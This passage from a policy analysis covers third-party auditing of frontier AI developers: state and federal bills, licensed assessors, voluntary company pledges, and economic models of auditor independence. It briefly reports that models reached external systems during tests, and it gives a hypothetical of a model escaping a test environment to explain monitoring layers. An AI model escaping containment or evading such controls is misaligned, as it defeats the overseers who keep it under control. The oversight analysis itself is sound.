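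The public version shows the early release, so the attorney general could sue over it. The maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.05 per cent of the developer's revenue. The following January, the developer chooses an auditor again and doesn't have to explain switching to a different one. An auditor who hopes to be rehired therefore has a reason to call the departures immaterial, and officials who cannot read the hidden passage are unlikely to notice.

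### New York's verifier bills and Virginia's study

Two pending New York bills would close much of this gap. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026) in May, and the Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed in July with the same provisions. They would amend the RAISE Act to require each large developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year, and would let the attorney general and the responsible state office inspect the unredacted report on request.

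The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework and identify any parts too vague to check. It would also judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. In the Illinois example, the verifier would review the redaction of a passage about the weights, and an official might also read the original.

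Developers could at first hire any verifier that had no financial stake in them, but from January 2029 they could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The state could withdraw accreditation and temporarily bar a verifier's staff from moving to a developer. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Neither bill has become law.

Virginia has gone less far, enacting a law that only commissions a study. DLA Piper reports that the law, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that a government licenses and supervises.

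### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2026, included the IVO idea. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have certified IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have hired an IVO to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The IVOs would have sent their audits to CAISI, according to a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

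Critics disagreed about whether the draft was too weak or too strict. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the draft's parts on frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the draft's sponsors, was seeking a September committee session and new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved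 eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. Every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any unauthorised access to model weights, whereas Illinois counts this access only if it results in death or injury.

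A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds for a category, so one that spent $12 billion but had $3 billion in revenue would need the annual auditor but no IVO, although its models might be as dangerous as those of developers with more revenue.

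The annual audit closely follows the Illinois clause, including the rules on competence, financial interests and fees, with two useful changes. The auditor gets access to staff and systems as well as records, and a developer that redacts a published document must also send the unredacted version to Commerce. The audit clause provides only for redacted copies, so it is not entirely clear that Commerce would receive the full audit report, but that is the more natural reading.

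### How a licensed assessor would work

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their staff, methods and tests. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's sources of income. It leaves fee arrangements to those rules and does not repeat the ban on result-dependent fees that applies to annual auditors.

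An IVO would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This is much harder than judging whether the developer had followed its own framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that one incident involving the model causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and carried a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would easily pass a simple cost-benefit test, although many people would refuse that risk. If the chance were 25 per cent, the expected loss would be $250 billion and the model would fail. No assessor can currently tell these two cases apart with much confidence, so two honest IVOs could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.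 A developer would then have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

The bill limits what a developer can do with an unwelcome finding. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so that the developer cannot get criticism softened before the regulator reads it. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion of it, and publish a redacted version of the report.

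If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, while a final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed based on new findings. Violating an order can bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

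The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few assessors could survive a billion-dollar judgment, so without this protection there might be no IVOs. But it also removes a legal risk that would make assessors careful in other fields, so the licensing office must do more to keep IVOs careful.

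### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate those who use AI.

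The federal bill would override state law immediately, but its own duties would start later. If Congress enacted the same text at the end of 2027, it would halt the first Illinois audits just as they were due to start, and large developers would have another year before they had to hire a federal auditor. The requirement for an IVO could come later still. Some companies that Illinois law covers would also permanently avoid the audit requirement. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an auditor under Illinois law but not under the federal bill. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal bill.

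The Illinois Act sets narrower terms for replacing its requirements with federal ones. A developer may comply with a federal law instead if the state has designated that law, and the state may designate it only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's.

### Two other federal proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board, but it has not become law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to the bill on 29 September 2026, the day leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

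Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published in October. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. New evaluators could therefore start work sooner, but a regulator could not punish a lax evaluator by revoking its licence. A company that expects to be assessed has an interest in both effects.

The table shows how far each text goes and whether it is law.

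| Text | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment | Who approves the assessor | Government access to the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in effect | Disclosure only | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Disclosure only | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | Annual audit | Nobody | No express right |
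| Virginia SB 384 | Law | Study of IVOs | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New York S. 10373 and A. 11636 | Bills | Annual verification | The state, from 2029 | On request |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Annual audit | Nobody | Probably automatic |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | IVO report at least every six months | Department of Commerce | Automatic |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | IVO audit | CAISI | IVO reports to CAISI |

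### The case for licensing

Without a licence, only the developer decides whether an assessor is good enough, and only the developer can punish it, by taking its business elsewhere. Licensing gives a second party, with different interests, the power to judge and punish assessors. It also means the government does not have to employ all the specialists itself. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act on the ground that it uses the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists while Commerce sets the licensing criteria.

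Fathom, the organisation that promotes the IVO model, hopes verifiers will compete in a marketplace, which in theory would lead them to develop better tests. But developers are the customers, and a developer may prefer a quick, undemanding assessment to a thorough one. Competition improves the tests only if the licensing office can recognise poor work and revoke licences for it.

The bill has won support from people who often disagree. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also sees flaws. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed it in September. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had earlier backed the nearly identical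 state laws as a route to a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that audits are unworkable for developers, but it is weaker evidence that the audits would be strict, since the bill would also free the company from the state rules.

### Capture, cost and the shortage of assessors

The most serious worry is capture, meaning that assessors come to serve the companies they assess. Only a handful of developers are likely to be very large. If six of them shared four IVOs, an IVO that lost one client could easily lose half its income. As a partial safeguard, the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the IVOs were. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes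 the yearly report as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons of finance. The report would help expose a problem, but the office can only recommend changes. The bill could have gone further by having Commerce assign IVOs to developers.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill begins too late because it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An auditor who studies a decision months later depends on what people wrote down when they made it. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not expressly require them to log safety decisions as they make them. An IVO with continuous access could ask for such logs, while the annual auditor of a smaller developer would have to rely on whatever records existed.

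Cost seems a weaker objection for the largest companies. A hypothetical, generous assessment cost of $10 million a year would be 0.3 per cent of the annual spending of a developer that just qualifies as very large, with $10 billion over three years. It would be 3 per cent for a developer that just qualifies as large, but that supports having tiers more than it counts against audits. Delay could matter more than fees, but neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

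The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to retain an IVO one year after Commerce first licensed one with capacity for a client. A single IVO able to serve one developer would start that one-year period for all of them. If no others appeared, most developers couldn't comply, and Commerce would be under pressure to license weak applicants. Strict licensing makes the shortage worse by excluding small groups with expertise in, say, biological risks that can't afford lawyers and compliance staff. The bill lets IVOs subcontract to such specialists, who would not need their own licence but would have to meet the same obligations for their part of the work. This seems a sensible compromise, although it leaves the specialists dependent on a few licence holders.

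The duty to retain an IVO depends on a new Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the IVOs and oversee them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill creates this post in only one line of its definitions. The rules would be due within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Current tests are so unreliable that a strict official might decide that no applicant qualified, and the duty to retain an IVO would then never begin.

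## What companies promised voluntarily and what they did

Congress has passed none of these bills and the Illinois audits start only in 2028, so American developers who use outside assessors mostly do so by choice or because they promised to. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that the companies would test their systems before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that this testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts". They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, including against insiders.

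The White House announcement said independent experts would carry out the testing "in part," so a developer could keep the promise by having one outside expert do a small part of the testing and doing the rest itself. The longer text was somewhat stricter, since it called for independent experts in the red teaming of every major release. But in July 2023 it applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. Eight more companies signed in September, and for them the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Apple signed in July 2024.

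The text also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in 2023 in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Senior managers did not have to see the results before deciding, and the outside experts might have tested an early version that the developer then trained further. A company could therefore release a model that outside experts had told it was dangerous without breaking its promise.

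### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording, and looked for evidence on each of the 16 signatories. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

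A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team discussed the rest.

The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the first signing. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

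| Company | Public evidence of outside red teaming | Red teaming of all the listed risks | Points for weight security (of 3) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2 | 80% |
| Google | Yes | No | 1 | 77% |
| Microsoft | No | No | 2 | 73% |
| Amazon | No | No | 1 | 67% |
| Meta | Yes | No | 0 | 67% |

Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for outside red teaming: the four in the table, plus Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming of every kind of risk named in the text. Those risks included a model's ability to copy itself and its effects when connected to tools or physical systems.

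The scores for weight security were much worse. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero out of three in the summary and three out of three in the detailed scores. The lower figure is probably right because, according to the accompanying text, no company received full marks and only Anthropic described an insider-risk programme. In either version, none of the six companies in the table documented all three protections.

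### What the scores miss

A score of zero does not show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a developer guards its weights could help a thief. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero because, as Wang and colleagues note, at least one company found something it could safely disclose about each of the three protections. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

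The points can also mislead. A developer that gave outside experts three weeks with its model but never mentioned it would score zero, while a competitor that gave them two days and described this in a blog post would score one. Anthropic earned its point by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts and by taking part in a public red-teaming event. The indicator did not cover how long the experts had, which version they tested or what they found.

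Some individual scores are debatable. Amazon received no point for external red teaming because the scorers found no relevant evidence, yet they noted under another indicator that Amazon reported using external red teaming without giving the results. With that point, nine companies would have passed instead of eight. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically received full marks for watermarking, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points. The scorers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it.

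Companies rated themselves even more generously than the researchers did. Meta considered its promise to share information about risks fulfilled because it had published material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

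The study cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, partly because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. This is plausible, because that group included the companies with the largest safety teams.

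MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done after one year, and six replied. Its article, which Wang and colleagues summarise, found more progress on red teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws. The two checks broadly agree, but both relied on what the companies chose to reveal. Both are also about two years old, so they are better evidence of how vague promises work than of what any developer does today.

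### From Seoul to state law

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. The eight commitments aimed to improve risk management and make companies more accountable and sufficiently transparent to outsiders.

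Wang and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum regards the frontier AI framework as the core of the Seoul commitments. A promise to write a framework is much easier to check than a promise of testing "in part" by independent experts, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Checking whether the company follows it requires an auditor with access to internal records.

California, New York and Illinois have since made frameworks compulsory for large developers, which supports the idea that voluntary practices can help lead to laws. But California and New York removed the audit clauses from their bills. Legislators may find it easiest to require what leading companies already do. If so, outside audits would have to become routine before most states required them. Two states are too few to be confident of that, and Illinois has already gone further than either.

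### The White House accord of September 2026

An executive order of June 2026 provided for a framework for government review of models, but the administration has not published it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer has met its terms, although Wang and colleagues could do this for the 2023 commitments.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the next pledge, a public two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during tests. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

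*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts.

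Suppose a model meant to stay in a closed test environment gets onto the internet. Internal controls should detect this and cut the connection, and the internal team should have tested the alarm beforehand. The outside auditor might stage an escape to test the alarm and read the records of earlier escapes. If the auditor finds that engineers had been switching off the alarm to save time, the board committee should hear about it from both the auditor and management.

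On paper, the accord is a considerable improvement on the 2023 text, which called for outsiders to help test the model. The accord calls for them to examine the company's controls, which Brundage and colleagues found assessors seldom did. The auditor can also report directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result.

The accord leaves out most of what would make the outside audit dependable. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish the findings. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

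Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come and examine such complex models, even though six companies must hire somebody to examine their controls under the accord.

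A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit would be taking a risk. A signatory that did not get an audit and never claimed to have one would probably face less risk.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later on what each company had done. The accord fits its signatories reasonably well, since it is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it was vague about almost everything else and at first had no dates.

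### The dates agreed in December

The six companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its board committee.

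The accord is now easier to check, but a company can meet the main deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies agreed to announce the timetable for their controls and to hire an auditor, but not to name the auditor, so one of them might have an auditor and never disclose it. None of the six seems to have announced by early December that it had hired one.

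The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A firm could monitor model safety by testing each new model without examining the company's controls.

Another difficulty is that the auditor is due a month before the standards it needs for an audit. In that month, a company may well ask its new auditor to help write them. An experienced auditor could improve them by objecting to a standard such as "test environments will be adequately contained" and suggesting one that it can check, such as "no test environment will have internet access unless two named managers approve". But the same firm would later be judging standards that it had helped to write. And since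 each company sets its own minimum, one with undemanding standards could pass easily, which is also a weakness of the Illinois audits.

### The criticism from an assessor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism of the accord. Desai welcomes the call for outside assessment but argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

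She also warns about assessors reviewing controls they helped design, and about favourable reports that cover only a narrow part of a system but that customers mistake for approval of the whole. She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, independent review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Assessors would also have to state in their reports what they left out.

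Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Required qualifications and accreditation would probably bring it business and, like strict licensing, might exclude small groups of specialists. These are reasons for more caution about her remedies, but they don't weaken her description of the accord, which plainly lacks the definitions she wants. To her credit, she argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, a limit that applies to her own firm.

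Her proposals would also leave the developer free to choose and pay its assessor. Disclosure would let readers see when an assessor earns a large share of its income from one developer, but it wouldn't reduce that share.

Desai sees some progress in the market. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which runs an AI certification scheme, have announced a joint product. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents. Quarterly testing suits models that change every few months, but tests of agents probably cover only part of the accord's scope, which includes chemical and biological risks.

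### The Paris Call

Another pledge followed on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

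The words "where appropriate" make the testing promise almost impossible to break, because a company that does no outside testing can say it did not think any was appropriate. The promise of alerts may be more useful, because if a serious incident becomes public and the other signatories never received an alert, somebody has clearly broken the promise.

### A first step, or a substitute for a law

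The signatories defend the White House accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and that "this is a start". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If all six have auditors by January, they will be a year ahead of the Illinois law. Legislators could also draw on some experience when deciding what auditors need to see and how long their work takes. A company that already pays for audits might come to favour a law that made its competitors pay for them too.

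There are also reasons to doubt that a law will follow. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling consensus on it "elusive". Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. That seems too absolute, since a competent auditor could find a broken alarm whether or not a law required the audit. His claim is more plausible if he means that a company can ignore what a voluntary auditor finds, or stop hiring one when money or time runs short.

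A pledge can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The companies had said they intended to follow those commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law requiring any of them to let an outsider test a model.

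## What economic theory predicts about assessors paid by the company they examine

The Illinois law, the EU's Code, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act all leave the choice of assessor mostly to the developer, which also pays the assessor. Economists have studied this arrangement for decades, mainly in accounting and credit ratings. Their models help explain when an assessor who finds a problem will report it, and what would make reporting more likely.

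### Finding a flaw and reporting it

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng describe this as one of the two most cited definitions in *Measuring audit quality*. At a frontier developer, the breach might be a poorly defended server that holds model weights, or a safety test that staff skipped before a release.

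An assessor's quality is the chance that it finds a serious flaw multiplied by the chance that it reports a flaw it has found. If an assessor finds 80 per cent of serious flaws and reports half of those, its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If ten developers each had a serious flaw, the public would hear about four of the flaws on average.

Because quality is the product of the two chances, more skill cannot make up for a lack of independence. Training this assessor's staff to find every flaw would raise its quality only to 0.5, while reporting 90 per cent of what they already find would raise it to 0.72. Quality is zero if an assessor never finds flaws or never reports them.

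Readers of a clean report can't tell whether the company had no flaw, the assessor missed it or the assessor found it and kept quiet. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that readers therefore rely on the auditor's brand name, which they can observe. Readers have less to rely on in frontier AI, because most specialist assessors are too new to have much of a brand name.

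### When silence costs less than honesty

Suppose an assessor has found a serious flaw and cares only about money. If it reports the flaw, there is a probability q that it loses the client, whose future business is worth R. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that someone later discovers what it knew, resulting in a loss L. The assessor reports the flaw if pL is greater than qR.

Suppose an assessor that stays silent about a problem has a 5% chance (p) of losing $40 million (L), while one that reports it has a 50% chance (q) of losing $10 million in business (R). The expected loss is $2 million from silence and $5 million from reporting, so an assessor that considers only money stays silent. The numbers are invented, and most assessors presumably have some professional pride. But with these numbers, an honest assessor gives up an average of $3 million each time it reports a problem.

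Accounting offers a rough comparison for p. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC, the US securities regulator, charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17 per cent. If three in ten misrepresentations came to light, which is a guess, the SEC would charge the auditor in about 5 per cent of all misrepresentations, detected or not. This is not an estimate of p, because auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case and a scandal can hurt them even if they are not charged.

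DeAngelo's theory explains where R and L might come from. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. To win the contract, the auditor may charge less than that year costs and expect to recover the difference in later years, when the work is cheaper. It loses this money if the client leaves early, so the client can pressure it by threatening to leave, even in a competitive market. L comes from the auditor's other clients, who may leave if they learn that it hid something. As Simunic and Stein explain, the profits expected from those clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

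The theory implies that assessors with more clients should be more independent. In the example, the loss of $40 million could represent four other clients worth $10 million each. If all clients are worth the same, R cancels out, and the assessor reports the flaw only if it has more than q/p other clients. Here q/p is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the assessor needs at least 11 other clients, or 12 in all. Higher fees would not change this number, because they would raise the value of every client equally.

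Few specialist assessors could have enough business at stake for honesty to pay, because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor that worked for six developers and nobody else would have $50 million at stake. Its expected loss from staying silent would be $2.5 million, while honesty would cost it $5 million. A large accounting firm could have enough at stake because it has thousands of other clients to lose, but only if those clients would care about a bad AI audit.

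Simunic and Stein call DeAngelo's argument mechanistic and point out that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve it relies on. They also find it vague on why a firm with more to lose should be better at discovering breaches. Kedia and colleagues found that the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the biggest audit firms. They acknowledge that those firms may do better work. But if the regulator is more lenient towards them, the firms with the most to lose (the largest L) face the lowest chance of being penalised (p).

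### Changing the odds

Each of the following changes would be enough, with these numbers, to make honesty the cheaper choice.

| Change | Expected cost of reporting (qR) | Expected cost of silence (pL) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $2 million | Silence |
| Re-checks raise p to 0.2 | $5 million | $8 million | Reporting |
| Liability raises L to $120 million | $5 million | $6 million | Reporting |
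| A third party assigns the assessor, so q is 0 | $0 | $2 million | Reporting |
| Weaker measures raise p to 0.1 and lower q to 0.35 | $3.5 million | $4 million | Reporting |

In a re-check, a second assessor repeats some of the first one's work. If re-checks catch four out of five hidden findings, a regulator would have to repeat about one assessment in five to raise p from 0.05 to 0.2. With six developers and annual audits, that is roughly one re-check a year, which seems affordable. The FRONTIER Act would allow such re-checks. But the second assessor must not depend on the developer for future work, or it will have the same reason to keep quiet.

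Liability is less dependable because assessors can't lose more than they have. A small firm with $30 million in assets and insurance would go bankrupt long before it paid $120 million, so its expected loss from silence could not exceed $1.5 million. Accounting has the same problem. Rothenberg recounts that in 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, arguing that unlimited liability was untenable without enough insurance. In Rothenberg's model, adding legal damages to the loss of reputation can lower audit quality. The near-immunity that the FRONTIER Act offers licensed assessors would keep L low for all of them, but its effect depends on how much a court could otherwise have collected.

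If a regulator assigns the assessor, as in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, the developer can no longer punish an honest report by hiring another firm. Even a small risk of exposure is then enough to favour honesty. But q falls to zero only if the developer has no influence over the next assignment and buys nothing else from the assessor, such as consulting. An assessor's employee who hopes to work for the developer also has a reason to please it, whoever assigned the firm. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

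An assigned assessor with a guaranteed fee also has less reason to work hard. For example, assignment might raise the chance of reporting a discovered problem from 0.5 to 0.95, while carelessness cuts the chance of discovering it from 0.8 to 0.4. Quality under DeAngelo's definition, the product of the two, would then fall from 0.40 to 0.38. Whoever assigns the assessors should therefore also check their work and stop using the careless ones.

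The last row of the table is perhaps the most realistic. Raising p to 0.1 and lowering q to 0.35 are just enough together, though neither is enough alone. A government that finds full assignment politically impossible could still get honest reports by combining occasional re-checks with, for example, multi-year contracts that a developer can't easily end.

### Trying several assessors

A developer can get a clean report even if every assessor is honest, by trying several and publishing the best result. This is called opinion shopping. If each assessor independently has a chance s of passing a flawed company, the chance that at least one of n assessors passes it is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

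Suppose s, the chance that one assessor gives a flawed company a clean report, is 0.3. If the company tries two assessors, its chance of getting at least one clean report is 51 per cent, and with three it is about 66 per cent. If the company had to publish all three reports, the chance that all of them were clean would be under 3 per cent. The same three assessments can therefore be nearly worthless or very informative, depending on whether the company may hide the bad ones.

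Readers who don't know that developers shop around for an assessor will trust clean reports too much. Suppose half of all developers have a serious flaw, each assessor independently misses it 30 per cent of the time, and sound developers always pass. If every developer uses one assessor, about 23 per cent of those with a clean report have a flaw. If flawed developers quietly try up to three, that share rises to about 40 per cent, even though the assessors are as accurate as before.

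The formula exaggerates the problem when assessors tend to make the same mistakes. If they all run the same tests, a company that fails one assessment will probably fail the others too. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this effect for companies that sell financial assets and can obtain several ratings but disclose only the most favourable. Shopping for ratings gains little when the assets are simple, because the ratings are similar, but it becomes worthwhile once the assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ.

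Frontier models are clearly at the complex end, since even competent assessors can disagree about how dangerous one is. Different methods are valuable if readers see all the results, because one team may notice what another missed. But if the developer can choose which results to show readers, different methods also give it more results to choose from.

Requiring developers to disclose every assessment would make it harder to hide bad reports, but developers could still shop for a favourable assessor before any assessment exists. The developer in the Illinois example had no bad report to hide when it chose the firm that planned to work mainly from documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest standardised terms of engagement, which would leave fewer differences between assessors for developers to shop for.

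### Does competition between assessors help?

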